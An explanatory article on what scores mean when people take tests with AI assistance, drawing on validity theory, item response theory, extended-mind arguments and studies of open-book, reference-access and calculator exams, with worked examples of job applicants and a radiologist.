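# What an Assessment Measures When the Person Assessed Has AI Assistance

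## What does a test score claim about a person?

An AI-assisted assessment is a test, trial task or checking exercise that a person completes with access to an AI system, usually a chatbot that can read documents and write answers. Employers and universities run such assessments to learn about people, and AI developers run them to learn what people can do with their models. The result combines the effects of the person's contribution, the tool's contribution and how well the two work together. Most of the vocabulary for discussing this problem comes from psychometrics, the study of educational and psychological measurement, where books and calculators raised milder forms of it.

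Suppose a company wants to hire someone to check suppliers' bills. It sends two applicants, Ruth and Daniel, the same contract and a year of invoices, and asks for a memo on whether the supplier overcharged. It lets both use an AI assistant. Ruth has the assistant draft the comparison, notices that the draft applies a price list that the contract replaced in June, and redoes the comparison for the second half of the year. Daniel pastes everything into the assistant and sends back its reply. The assistant's answers vary between runs, and in Daniel's run it happened to use the right price list. Both memos reach the same correct figure and get the same score.

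*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) develops a theory of tests for this situation and concludes that a score earned in Daniel's way measures the AI. The company ran the exercise to learn about Ruth and Daniel, not to get a memo, which it could have asked the assistant for itself.

### Construct and validity

Psychometricians call the attribute that a test is supposed to measure the construct. Here it might be skill in judging whether a financial check is right. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of a score for a particular use. That wording follows the joint standards of the three main American associations in the field. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, treats those standards as a consensus after a century of disagreement.

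On this definition, the bill-checking task is neither valid nor invalid in itself. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, the 1995 article behind much of the modern view, Messick argued that validity is a property of what the scores mean, not of the test, because scores depend on the people who respond and the setting as well as on the questions. Messick also separated two inferences that are easy to confuse when marking finished work. A reader of a student's portfolio may draw conclusions about the quality of the pieces or about the student's knowledge and skill, and each conclusion needs its own support. The company has good grounds for thinking that both memos are correct, but much weaker grounds for any belief about what Ruth or Daniel would do with a memo that was wrong.

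*Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) explains this point to clinical teachers with a medical comparison. The blood test for prostate-specific antigen is reliable and its results correlate with prostate cancer, yet doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because levels are often high in men without cancer and treating the cancers it finds often does not improve the outcome. Once a doctor has diagnosed the disease, the same test is a useful marker of it. The laboratory procedure is the same in both cases, but the doctor wants to draw a different conclusion from the result.

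Daniel broke no rule. In *Validity matters more than cheating*, Dawson, Bearman and colleagues (2024) argue that universities should put validity first even where a rule exists. In their view, using AI becomes unacceptable when it threatens validity, and a student's submission is valid if it represents what the student can do. A marker who gives no credit for pasted work is then assessing the student, not punishing them, because the work provides no evidence of the capability in question. They also conclude that an assignment is of little use for high-stakes decisions if it depends on students not using AI and the university has no way to enforce this.

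### Two threats to the interpretation

Messick named two general ways for an interpretation to fail. One is construct under-representation, which means that the test is too narrow and leaves out something important. If the company wants people who catch an assistant's mistakes, a task on which the assistant makes none gives Ruth no chance to show whether she can. A test with the assistant switched off could also be too narrow if the job consists largely of working with one.

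Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something other than the construct. Some factors make a task harder for certain people. Messick's example is a test of subject knowledge with heavy reading demands, which gives poor readers scores that are too low. An applicant who understands contracts but has never used the company's assistant might lose marks in a similar way. Other factors make a task easier, which Messick called construct-irrelevant easiness. This happens when a clue in the format gives away the answer, or when a musician in a sight-reading exam already knows the piece. Peh and colleagues count copying an AI's answer as a source of this easiness, along with older sources such as cheating and test-wiseness (skill at taking tests as such), and consider it unusually powerful. That seems right, because an assistant may be able to do every task on the paper, while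 a clue in the format helps with only one question.

A longer or more consistent test may not expose the problem, because Messick defines irrelevant variance as *reliable*, meaning that the differences it causes come back each time. If some applicants always paste and others never do, and the assistant is good at the tasks, the applicants who paste will do well on both Monday's version and Friday's, so a statistician who checks only the consistency of the marks will find nothing wrong.

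Messick noted that people can also disagree about what counts as irrelevant. Skill in communicating mathematical ideas is irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge, but relevant to a test of what American mathematics teachers called mathematical power, a broader attribute. Likewise, whether skill with an assistant is relevant to the company's test depends on what the company set out to measure, which could be any of several things.

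### From a performance to a decision

The psychometrician Michael Kane turned these ideas into a procedure. In *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990), he complained that the literature covered how to collect evidence in some depth but offered very little guidance on which evidence to collect, so test developers could pick whatever was most convenient. He proposed writing out the interpretation as an argument, a series of inferences from the score to a conclusion and perhaps to a decision, and then collecting evidence on the assumptions that look most doubtful. The later form of the theory, which Cook and Hatala set out, has four inferences: from the performance to a score, from the score to performance across the range of similar test tasks, from there to performance in real life, and finally to a decision.

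The company has little trouble scoring the memos. The figure in each memo is correct and the marker recognises this, so the mark accurately describes the memo. It would not describe well how the applicant worked, which the marker never saw.

Generalisation, the step to similar tasks, is shaky for both applicants because one memo is so little evidence. Peh and colleagues stress the old finding that a person's score on a performance test depends heavily on which tasks they happen to get, so that a dependable score requires many tasks. The company would therefore learn more from ten more sets of invoices, but it might not find anything wrong with Daniel, who would keep getting about as many right as the assistant does.

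The difference between the two could start to cost money at extrapolation, the step from the test to the job itself. Daniel's results carry over to the job as long as the company keeps the same assistant and the bills resemble those in the test. They may not carry over when a supplier sends a contract that the assistant misreads or that is too confidential to paste anywhere. Ruth's results probably apply to a wider range of work, although a single memo does not establish that either.

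The difference comes from a step that the four-part chain leaves implicit. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (Burstein and LaFlair, 2024) describes how Chapelle and colleagues added further inferences to Kane's scheme in their work on the TOEFL, an English test for university applicants. One of these, explanation, is the assumption that the performance comes from the construct. This is the inference that AI help weakens most directly. The company infers from a good memo that the applicant has good judgement, and in Daniel's case that inference is false although everything before it is true. That also weakens extrapolation, since the company's main reason for expecting good work under new conditions was its belief about the applicant's judgement.

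Test developers have seen this link fail before. Some candidates padded essays by repeating the question, or scattered rare and irrelevant words through them, to fool automated scoring programs. Burstein and LaFlair count such essays as failures of explanation, since the writing does not represent the candidate's ability to do the task. A careful human reader could have spotted that these essays were bad work with high marks. Daniel's memo poses a harder problem because it is good work, and a careful reader would pass it.

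Someone at the company might reply that it needs correct memos and doesn't care how Daniel reasons. This reply has some force. Messick allowed that if a tester only wants to predict performance in a job that requires both reading and subject knowledge, the test's reading demands are relevant to the prediction. Similarly, Daniel's mark may be a fair forecast of the memos he and this assistant would produce together. But the company would have to give up the claim about his judgement, and it might then question what Daniel himself contributes.

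Researchers disagree about whether validity should cover the last link, from a belief about the applicant to a decision. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that psychologists use "validity" for two incompatible concerns: the support for what a score means and the support for what someone does with it. Shepard defends the joint definition as a single idea. The hiring case gives Cizek some support, because the company could measure Ruth's judgement perfectly and still have good reasons not to hire her. But the dispute is partly about the word. Under either definition, the company needs both evidence about the applicant and a reason to act on it, and evidence that the memos are correct is not enough to support the claim about judgement.

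### Three scores

The company knows how each applicant did with the assistant. To interpret that, it would help to know two further things. The terms are these:

- The **unaided score** is what the person achieves without the AI. It needs a note of which other tools the person had, since "without AI" may still include a spreadsheet and a search engine.
- The **assisted score** is what the person achieves with the AI available, whether or not they make much use of it.
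- The **AI-alone score** is what the AI achieves on the same tasks when no person contributes any skill, for instance when someone pastes in the instructions and takes the first reply.

Suppose the company set twenty similar tasks instead of a single memo. The assistant alone gets 14 right. Daniel gets 5 right unaided, with only a spreadsheet, and 14 with the assistant, the same as the assistant alone. Ruth gets 12 right unaided and 18 with the assistant, four more than the assistant alone. On any one task with the assistant, Daniel succeeds with probability 0.7 and Ruth with probability 0.9. If their successes are independent, both produce a correct memo 63 per cent of the time, so a company that sets only one task will usually see two equally good applicants.

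### Ability, difficulty and the chance of success

Raw counts like these depend on how hard the tasks were. Twelve right out of twenty is impressive on a hard set and ordinary on an easy one. Item response theory, the family of statistical models behind many large testing programmes, deals with this by placing people and tasks on one scale. Each person has an ability, written θ (theta), and each task a difficulty, written *b*. The chance of success depends on the gap between them:

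$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

This formula traces the logistic curve, which is shaped like a stretched S. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. A person whose ability is 1 has a 73 per cent chance on a task of difficulty 0, because 1/(1 + e⁻¹) is about 0.73, and a 27 per cent chance on a task of difficulty 2. The chance never reaches 0 or 1, however wide the gap between ability and difficulty. Peh and colleagues also give a version that multiplies this gap by another number, the discrimination, which makes the curve steeper for some tasks than for others. The formula above sets the discrimination to 1.

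Testers use the formula in reverse, working out the ability that best fits the successes and failures they observe. If all twenty bill-checking tasks have difficulty 0, Daniel's 5 successes without the assistant correspond to an ability of about −1.1, and Ruth's 12 to about 0.4. Daniel's 14 successes with the assistant correspond to about 0.85. An analyst who received only that last figure for Daniel, and compared it with Ruth's unaided result, would rank him as more able than Ruth.

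The formula has no term for the assistant, so the analyst can't tell from the calculation that Daniel used one. The assistant raised Daniel's results by about 1.95 points on the scale. Adding 1.95 to Daniel's ability gives the same chance of success as subtracting 1.95 from the difficulty of every task, so Daniel's assisted results alone can't show whether the assistant made Daniel better or the tasks easier. The analyst would need more data or further assumptions to distinguish the two.

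### Two kinds of test in AI safety

Researchers who study AI risks run experiments with the same structure as the company's trial task. A human uplift study gives some participants access to an AI and others a stated alternative, such as internet search only, then compares how well they carry out a task, often one relevant to misuse, such as laboratory work in biology. Developers and governments can use the results to decide what safeguards a model needs before release. They may decide badly if they mistake a fact about the particular volunteers, or about the model working alone, for the effect of AI access.

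In an AI-assisted overseer evaluation, people judge whether an AI's output or conduct is correct or acceptable while an AI helps them, for example by pointing out possible errors. Researchers then compare these verdicts with answers they already know. Developers who plan to rely on human review of work too long or difficult for people to check alone need to know whether reviewers would notice when the helper is wrong. But a reviewer can earn a high score by repeating a good helper's verdicts, without ever noticing its mistakes.

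## What could a score earned with AI help be a measure of?

The company that set the invoice tasks could be trying to measure any of four attributes of Ruth and Daniel. In what follows, *U* is a person's unaided score, *S* is their assisted score, and *A* is the AI-alone score on the same tasks.

- **Unaided skill** is how well a person does a given kind of task without AI, using whatever other tools the tester specifies. *U* estimates it.
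- **System performance** is how well a particular person and a particular AI do the task together under stated conditions. *S* estimates it, and the tester makes no attempt to divide the credit.
- **Contribution** is the difference the person makes to the joint result, compared with what the AI would have produced without a skilled person. The simplest estimate is *S* − *A*, which is negative if the person makes the AI's work worse.
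- **Skill in using the tool** is the ability to get good work out of an AI by choosing what to ask, supplying what it lacks and telling good output from bad. It shows when two people who do equally well alone get different results with the same AI.

On the company's twenty tasks, Ruth's contribution is 4 and Daniel's is 0. The gain from AI access, *S* − *U*, is a poor measure of skill in using the tool. Daniel gained nine tasks and Ruth only six because he started lower, even though all he did was paste. To judge Ruth's skill with the assistant, the company would have to compare her with other people who get about 12 right alone. Whether such people differ in any stable way is an empirical question.

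Peh and colleagues build their test around contribution, which they define as more than a difference in scores. It also includes how far a recipient can trust the joint product, and the person's ownership of it, which they check by switching the AI off and asking candidates about the work they have just sent. They don't test knowledge of the job, so the task materials contain every fact the work needs. This suits work with invoices and contracts, but it would be hard to do in medicine, because task materials can't replace the years of training a doctor needs to recognise a wrong diagnosis.

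### Effects with a tool and effects of it

Education researchers faced part of this choice long before chatbots. In 1991, *Partners in Cognition*, by Salomon, Perkins and Globerson, distinguished two ways a computer can improve someone's thinking. Effects *with* a technology are changes in performance while the person works with it. Effects *of* a technology are changes that remain when the person later works without it. A later work, *Novel Constructivist Learning Environments and Novel Technologies*, gives the example of a pianist who plays more rhythmically with a metronome running, which is an effect *with* the metronome. An effect *of* the metronome would be better rhythm after the pianist turns it off. Salomon and his co-authors held that both kinds of effect depend on the person's mindful engagement, so access to the tool doesn't guarantee either.

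The rise from *U* to *S* is an effect with the AI. An effect of the AI is a change in *U*, which a single unaided score can't show. Daniel's 5 out of 20 may be the best he could ever do unaided, or his unaided score may have fallen during a year of pasting AI output. To find out, the company would need his unaided score from before that year, or unaided scores from a similar group who had worked without AI.

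### Person and tool as one thinker

Two years later Perkins, one of the three, took a more radical position in *Person-plus* (1993). He asked why nobody counts a student's well-organised history notebook as part of what the student has learned. He called the person without resources the "person-solo" and the person together with their surroundings the "person-plus", and proposed treating the person-plus as the thing that thinks and learns. His *equivalent access hypothesis* holds that thinking depends on what knowledge is available, in what form, and how easily the person can find it and build on it. On this view, whether the knowledge is inside or outside the person's head makes no difference in principle, though Perkins granted that notes and memory are not interchangeable in practice.

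Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue for a similar view in *The Extended Mind*, using the computer game Tetris, in which players turn falling shapes to fit gaps. Turning a shape with a button takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while turning it mentally takes about 1,000. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape fits. If a brain implant did the turning, most people would call it part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no good reason to treat the button differently.

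Clark and Chalmers then extend the argument to beliefs. Inga remembers that a museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he always carries. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as Inga did, because the notebook plays the same role in his life as memory does in hers. Gertler, a critic of the paper, separates the argument about processing from the argument about beliefs and considers the one about beliefs more contentious. A tester who wants to score a person and an AI together needs only the argument about processing.

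Applied to tests, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. A test should show how well people will do a certain kind of work.
2. People who do this work will have the AI available whenever they need it.
3. Whether a process is part of someone's thinking depends on what it does, not on whether it happens inside a head.
4. In this work, the AI does things that would count as thinking if the person did them mentally.
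5. Therefore the person and the AI together do the thinking in this work.
6. Therefore the test should assess them together, and *S* is the right score.

Premise 2 fails if someone can take the tool away. Clark and Chalmers anticipated this objection, which they link to the ideal of a "Naked Mind", where real thinking is only what a person can do anywhere, without tools. They agree that this portable core is interesting in its own right, but reply that reliable access is enough, since people also lose mental abilities when they are asleep or drunk. On this view, whether premise 2 holds depends on whether a given job provides reliable access to the tool. An employer hiring for its own offices, with its own AI, may be able to accept the premise. A body that licenses people to work anywhere has less reason to, because an employee who changes jobs leaves the employer's AI behind, whereas Otto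 takes his notebook with him.

Everyone may also have the same tool. Otto wrote his notebook himself, but the company gives every applicant an identical assistant, so anyone who pastes can expect to get about 14 right. Someone could accept the argument through step 5 and still reject step 6 because the company needs to tell its applicants apart. This objection doesn't apply if the company only wants to forecast the quality of its memos.

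The objection that tools can be wrong is stronger. Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto who once wrote 51st Street in his notebook by mistake, and they conclude that the twin believes the museum is there. On this view, an error in the tool is an error of the person and tool together. That is a fair way to score a joint result, but it leaves little room for a person who notices the tool's mistake. In their account, Otto's case is convincing partly because he automatically endorses whatever he finds in the notebook. Daniel treats the assistant that way and Ruth does not, so the assistant is a better candidate for part of Daniel's mind than of Ruth's, although an employer would prefer Ruth. A defender could turn to the Tetris argument, which does not concern belief, but it does not address unreliable tools because the Tetris button never turns a shape the wrong way.

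Perkins limited his own thesis too. He rejected what he called the "fingertip effect", the assumption that people make good use of a support because it is there. Students with word processors, for instance, mostly corrected spelling and style and rarely restructured their texts the way experienced writers did. This is a reason to treat skill in using a tool as a separate attribute. Perkins also thought that "higher-order knowledge", such as strategies for solving problems and standards for justifying an answer, should mostly stay in the person, because people need it constantly and in many settings.

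*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on people working with AI, argues that lasting gains come when AI functions as an internalised part of the user's thinking. It also reports that teams of people and AI tend to do worse than the AI alone on judgement and decision tasks, though they do better in creating content. Where the team does worse than the AI alone, a tester who sees only the team's score cannot tell that the person is lowering it.

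### When the work changes and the test does not

The best case for measuring assisted performance rests on premises 1 and 2 and does not need any theory of mind. Gui (2026), in *When the Target Domain Changes*, observes that university students increasingly read, draft, revise and translate with AI, while English tests such as TOEFL and IELTS still measure what applicants can do alone. Gui calls this mismatch *AI-mediated construct drift*, in which AI changes the abilities the real setting requires while the tasks, marking criteria and interpretation of scores are still based on unaided performance.

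Routine statistical checks may miss a change in what the scores measure. The scores can stay consistent, and examiners can still agree with one another. They can also still correlate with scores from other English tests, because those tests rest on the same assumption about how students work.

Gui thinks unaided tests still have meaning, because a student needs English to judge whether a translation is plausible or a summary accurate. But Gui would limit what the scores are used to claim. They can support a statement about "unaided academic English proficiency", but a statement about readiness for academic communication that involves AI needs further evidence. Gui would collect that evidence with a separate measure, for which every candidate has the same restricted assistant, and would keep general skills such as checking sources out of the English score. Including those skills would make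 applicants from non-English-speaking backgrounds, usually the only ones universities require to take English tests, prove skills that native speakers are not asked to prove.

Gui presents construct drift as a hypothesis and offers no new data. English scores predicted university results only modestly even before students used AI, so a weak correlation today would not show that AI was the cause. A better test, which Gui recommends, is to give the same students parallel tasks with and without AI and see which set of scores better predicts coursework done with AI.

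*Generative AI as a Design Variable* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) proposes that designers of science tests decide what they want to measure before they set the rules on AI. If they want to measure how students work with AI in the subject, they should *require* it. Otherwise, they can *scaffold*, which means letting AI help without doing the reasoning that the test is about. Scaffolding is suitable if AI would do little harm to the evidence of students' reasoning, if limits on the AI could protect that evidence, or if conversation with an AI could bring out new evidence. If AI would spoil the evidence and neither remedy would work, designers should *restrict* it.

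Gao and colleagues' physics tasks show how easily what a task measures can change. In one, students looked for physical impossibilities in an AI-made picture of a child swinging a water balloon, then used AI to produce a better picture and a diagram of the forces. The researchers scored how much students used physics to direct the AI and, separately, how well they criticised its output. They point out that if the teacher instead supplied the AI's picture and diagram and asked only for the errors, the task would measure judgement in physics and no longer skill in using AI.

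These tasks also depend on what the researchers call an accuracy ceiling, meaning that the AI consistently misses at least one error that an expert has identified. Otherwise, students could reach the top marks without using any physics. Gao and colleagues confirmed that the ceiling held for their tasks but warn that better models may remove it. The sample answers on one task sheet name models from August and September 2025, so a teacher would have to check the tasks again before using them now. Their scheme matches rules on AI to a construct that the designer still has to choose.

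### Reasons to keep testing people without AI

A test of AI use can quickly become outdated, a problem that tests of unaided skill do not have. *Assessing AI skills* (Arieli-Attali, Beigman Klebanov and colleagues, 2025) describes a task from June 2024 in which Israeli ninth-graders planned a class trip with ChatGPT and checked its answers. Chatbots working in Hebrew then invented restaurants and distances, so the students had plenty to correct. By March 2025 the answers were almost entirely accurate, and correcting them no longer gave students much practice in critical thinking.

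Their other concern is *washback*, the influence of tests on teaching. If an exam asks students to brainstorm with AI, schools may have them practise that and spend less time on thinking alone or with other people. The worry is plausible, although they offer no evidence that this has happened. They also argue that testing only unaided work, or only work done with AI, would be too narrow, because people now exercise creativity both ways.

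Their second study shows why an assisted product may be poor evidence of a student's own planning. They had 72 students devise a one-hour group activity, ask ChatGPT to improve the plan, and compare the two versions. Only 21 per cent made a thoughtful comparison, while 45 per cent said they did not know or left the question blank. In the earlier study, with ten students, the first plans had almost no connection with what the students then did with the chatbot. The students generally made a vague request and took their direction from its answer.

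Woodworth, Kharbach and Doe (2026), in *Validity Architecture for AI Integrated Assessment (VAAI)*, make the stronger claim that AI help collapses a construct, rather than just making it harder to measure, when working unaided is part of what the construct means. They add that testers may not treat aided and unaided scores as equivalent without arguing for it. Both points seem right, but they do not identify the constructs for which unaided work is essential. A tester needs a separate reason to call it essential, such as the likelihood that the person will have to work without AI or judge whether its output is correct.

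This choice is about what to measure, not about honesty. Dawson and colleagues note that scholars disagree about which acts are cheating, and they find the usual reasons for condemning it open to objection. For example, cheating may reduce how much a student learns, but so may a part-time job, and nobody punishes students for that. They worry most that universities will certify abilities their graduates lack. They therefore treat access to AI as a condition of the test, and think students need to be prepared for work with AI and sometimes assessed without it.

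Using AI can then be a problem in one test and necessary in another. Pasting from an AI ruins a measure of unaided skill, but in Peh and colleagues' test, a candidate who never uses the AI fails because the marker has no evidence of how that person works with it. A university has to decide which ability it is assessing before it can ask, as Dawson and colleagues do, whether a submission represents what the student can do.

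### One radiologist, four verdicts

Suppose a hospital asks a radiologist, Dr Novak, to read 1,000 old chest scans for which it knows the correct diagnosis. For each scan she writes down her own reading, looks at the AI's reading and then gives a final one. Her own readings are right 780 times, the AI's 920 times and her final readings 890 times. The hospital expects at least 850. Colleagues whose own readings are about as accurate as hers average 840 with the same AI.

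| | Final reading right | Final reading wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI right (920 scans) | 850 | 70 |
| AI wrong (80 scans) | 40 | 40 |

As a measure of unaided skill, the record suggests she is weak. She gets 780 right without the AI, so the hospital should not leave her to read scans alone when it is out of service. That figure may slightly understate her skill, since a reader who knows that the AI's answer is coming may look less carefully.

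If the hospital cares about system performance, she passes with 890, because its patients get readings that meet the required standard as long as she and this AI work together.

Her contribution is 890 − 920 = −30. She corrected 40 of the AI's errors but wrongly overruled it 70 times, so if all errors are equally bad, the hospital would do better to use the AI's readings without her. But medical errors are rarely equally bad, so the number of correct readings alone doesn't show whether she helps. Suppose all 40 corrections were tumours the AI had missed, and all 70 new errors were false alarms. Her contribution is then positive if a missed tumour is more than 70/40 = 1.75 times as bad as a false alarm, as most doctors would surely say it is.

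She seems skilled at using the tool, with 50 more correct readings than colleagues of similar unaided skill. A hospital might well choose her to train others to use this AI, even if it had decided that she should not read scans alone. If the hospital later bought a different AI, her 780 would still be valid, but it would have to measure the other three again.

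## What did open books and calculators change about exams?

The book is the oldest tool that examiners allow in exams, and the pocket calculator came later. Students can consult textbooks or notes in an open-book exam, but in a closed-book exam they work from memory, so their score is unaided. Books and calculators are much simpler than AI assistants, so their effect on scores is easier to see.

### Scores with and without the book

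*Comparing Open-Book and Closed-Book Examinations* (Durning, Dong and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 37 studies, almost all from single institutions, and found that students typically scored about the same in both formats or higher without the book.

The average scores reflect students' preparation and the choice of questions as well as access to the book, so they don't show that books hinder students. Where preparation differed, students tended to study more for the closed-book exam, and most had little or no practice with open-book exams. Examiners may also set different questions when they know students can look up facts.

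Agarwal, Karpicke and colleagues (2008), in *Examining the Testing Effect with Open- and Closed-Book Tests*, removed both complications. Their students read passages of about 1,000 words on subjects such as wolves and the Voyager spacecraft, then answered seven short questions on each. The questions were the same in both formats, and the students did not know while reading whether a test would follow or what kind it would be. A week later they answered the questions again, all without the passages. The second of two experiments, with 48 students, gave these results as percentages of the available marks:

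| What students did in the first session | First test | A week later, closed book |
|---|---|---|
| Read the passage once, no test | – | 40 |
| Read it three times, no test | – | 54 |
| Read it, then took a closed-book test | 67 | 55 |
| The same, then checked their answers against the passage | 65 | 66 |
| Read it, then took an open-book test | 81 | 66 |
| Took an open-book test without reading it first | 83 | 59 |

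Having the book raised scores by about 15 points when preparation and questions were the same. A week later, the open-book group did no better than students who had taken a closed-book test and checked their answers. The first experiment, with 36 students, showed a similar pattern.

The last two rows matter more for assessment. With the passage in front of them, students who had never seen it scored 83 and students who had already read it scored 81. The questions covered facts and ideas in the passage, so students could look up most of the answers. Nobody could have told from the first test alone which students had studied. A difference appeared a week later, but it was 7 points in this experiment and only 2 in the first experiment.

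Other research on whether students remember more after open-book or closed-book tests is inconclusive. *Does Test Format Affect Learning?*, a meta-analysis of 44 results from 3,499 people, found no significant difference between the formats, but its margin of error is wide enough that either could have a substantial advantage. *Does the Format of an Assessment (Closed Book or Open Book)* (2023), a literature review, found a lower rate of forgetting after closed-book tests. This may be partly because an open-book score includes answers that the student looked up but never knew, so some of the later drop comes from losing the book rather than from forgetting.

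Permission to use a book can also affect students before the exam starts. Agarwal and Roediger, in *Expectancy of an open-book test decreases performance on a delayed closed-book test*, found that students who expected an open-book test remembered less when they later took a closed-book one. Taking away a tool without warning therefore may not show how well people would have done if they had prepared to work without it. A tester who wants an unaided score has to tell candidates in advance that they won't have the tool.

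### Do the two formats rank people alike?

The average scores leave open whether the two kinds of exam measure the same thing. Suppose four students sit a closed-book exam and two different open-book exams:

| Student | Closed book | Open-book exam A | Open-book exam B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aisha | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Ben | 50 | 60 | 40 |
| Carla | 60 | 70 | 70 |
| Dev | 70 | 80 | 50 |
| **Average** | **55** | **65** | **55** |

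Exam A raises every student's mark, and so the average, by 10 points, which means anyone who knows a student's mark on it can work out the closed-book mark exactly. Exam B leaves the average unchanged but reshuffles the students, so a mark on it doesn't help predict the closed-book mark. The correlation with closed-book marks, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, is 1 for exam A and 0 for exam B. A tester who compared only the averages would wrongly conclude that exam A had changed what was measured and exam B had not.

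Exam researchers therefore usually look at the correlation between scores. *Should essays and other “open-ended”-type questions retain a place*, which compares essay and multiple-choice exams in medicine, explains that if the scores correlate highly, the two formats are essentially measuring the same thing. It cites a meta-analysis that found a correlation of 0.92 when the questions in the two formats matched closely, and 0.85 when they did not.

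Some of the most direct evidence on open-book and closed-book exams comes from the medical school at Groningen in the Netherlands. Each exam there has a closed-book part on knowledge doctors must be able to recall at once, and an open-book part on knowledge they may look up. *Open-book tests assessed* (Heijne-Penninga, 2010) reports a correlation of only 0.3 between scores on the two parts among 239 second-year students.

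A low correlation can simply mean that the tests are imprecise. If each score contains random error, even two versions of the same test will not agree perfectly. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that is not random error:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r_{\text{observed}}}{\sqrt{\text{reliability}_1 \times \text{reliability}_2}}$$

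Reliabilities for these exams ranged from 0.71 to 0.85. Even if both parts had a reliability of 0.71, the corrected correlation would be only 0.3/0.71, or about 0.42, yet the corrected correlations for two earlier cohorts at the same school were 0.96 and 0.94. There is some reason to distrust the lower figure, because the accompanying table describes the scores as proportions of right answers but gives the closed-book scores a standard deviation of 0.6, which is impossible for numbers between 0 and 1.

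Neither result isolates the effect of the book, because the two parts covered different knowledge. The closed-book part also had 70 questions and the open-book part had 30, which may partly explain why students reported studying 20 hours a week for the closed-book part and 11 for the open-book part. A cleaner study would give the same people matched questions with and without the book.

Even a correlation close to 1 would not show that open-book and closed-book exams measure the same ability, because two different abilities can go together in a particular group. Doctors who know a lot of medicine may also be good at looking things up, since they know which words to search for. Scores on the two exams would then correlate highly even if the open-book exam depended heavily on searching. If a school trained its weaker students to search, their open-book scores might rise while their closed-book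 scores stayed the same, and the correlation would fall.

A high correlation also doesn't make two scores interchangeable. Exam A correlates perfectly with the closed-book exam, but if the pass mark is 60, two students pass the closed-book exam and three pass exam A. A correlation of 0.92 leaves about 15 per cent of the variation in one score unexplained by the other, which can matter to someone near the pass mark.

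### Doctors who may look things up

Medical boards have studied this question with practising doctors, who normally look things up at work. *Effect of access to an electronic medical resource on performance characteristics* (Lipner, Brossman and colleagues, 2017) is the best-designed of these studies. It randomly assigned 825 American physicians to take the same exam with or without UpToDate, an online medical reference, and with normal or extra time. Doctors with UpToDate took an average of 110 seconds per question, compared with 79 for those without it.

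The questions separated stronger from weaker doctors slightly better when the reference was available, with average discrimination (the steepness of the logistic curve) rising from 0.34 to 0.39. The researchers found that one strong dimension accounted for the answers, and concluded that the exam measured the same thing in both formats. Lipner said in a statement from ABIM (2017), the certifying board that ran the trial, that the open-book exam had not become solely a test of finding information.

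That modest conclusion seems justified, but the stronger claim, that the exam measured the same thing with and without the reference, is less certain. Each doctor took only one version, so the trial could not show whether the same people would score highest on both. A mixture of knowledge and searching skill can also look like a single dimension if doctors who have more of one tend to have more of the other.

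References can also change what a timed exam measures, because looking things up takes time. *Effects and Unforeseen Consequences of Accessing References* (2018), a study of 546 physicians in a medical subspecialty, found average scores of 534 with references and 473 without, after adjusting for the doctors' earlier exam results. But doctors with references were about 13 times as likely to finish a section with less than a minute left. Some of the differences among their scores may have come from how well they managed the time they spent searching.

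*Examining the Construct Stability of the Family Medicine Certification Scale* (O'Neill, Stelter and Wang, 2024) compared the difficulty of 298 questions that were used in both of the formats in which American family doctors can renew their certificates. One format is a one-day closed-book exam that allows about 1.3 minutes per question. In the other, doctors answer questions online over several years, with access to references and five minutes per question.

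The correlation between the questions' difficulty in the two formats was 0.56. It would have been almost perfect if references and extra time had made every question easier by the same amount. In the online format, 43 per cent of the questions were easier, 20 per cent were harder and the rest showed no significant change. Almost all the easier ones contained words that a doctor could type into a search engine to find or narrow down the answer within two or three minutes. Many of the harder ones described complicated patients and needed several searches. Different doctors answered in the two formats, so references and time may not explain every change.

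The board handles this by treating a question that behaves differently in the new format as a new question with its own difficulty. It can then fairly apply the same pass mark if both formats measure the same ability. This method can't show that they do, and O'Neill and colleagues themselves suspect that the online format also measures how quickly and accurately candidates search.

An average gain can also hide large differences between people. *Changes in Family Medicine Certification Examination Performance in Longitudinal Assessment* (Virani, Fleischer and Peterson, 2025) compared the same two formats and found that doctors in the online format scored 39 points more on average than their records predicted. Those who did well beat their predictions by 100 points, while those predicted to fail did worse than expected. But the doctors chose their own format, and the online version differs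 from the one-day exam in more than access to references. The researchers link the gains to learning from repeated questions and quick feedback.

### Calculators, one item at a time

Mathematics examiners had to consider how a tool affected individual questions, which test developers call items. Bridgeman, Harvey and Braswell (1995), in *Effects of Calculator Use on Scores on a Test of Mathematical Reasoning*, studied calculators a year after the SAT, an American university admissions test, began allowing them. Peh and colleagues report that the effects varied from item to item. Dorans and Lawrence (1994), in *Optional Use of Calculators on a Mathematical Test*, had already examined SAT items that become inappropriate when students can use a calculator.

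*Experimental Study of the Effects of Calculator Use* tested calculators on Advanced Placement calculus exams for American school students and found that calculators substantially improved results on only 3 of 40 items in the first section. Scores in that section were less consistent when students had calculators, though Lipner and colleagues' trial might lead one to expect the opposite. Students whose calculators could draw graphs or take derivatives did better than those with ordinary scientific ones.

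*Effects of Calculator Availability on GRE Quantitative Questions* (2008) examined the mathematics questions in an American exam for admission to postgraduate study. Bridgeman, Cline and Levin estimated that a calculator would raise the percentage of correct answers by about four points on the questions it was likely to affect. Most questions needed no adjustment for calculator use. A total score may therefore change very little even when test-takers use the calculator for most of the work on a few questions.

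The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tests American schoolchildren, sorts its mathematics items by their relation to the calculator. An item is calculator-inactive if solving it neither requires nor suggests a calculator. It is calculator-neutral if students can reasonably solve it without a calculator, though some may choose to use one. It is calculator-active if it would be difficult or very slow to solve without one. A question about fencing a square garden can fall into any of the three classes, depending on how the examiner words it:

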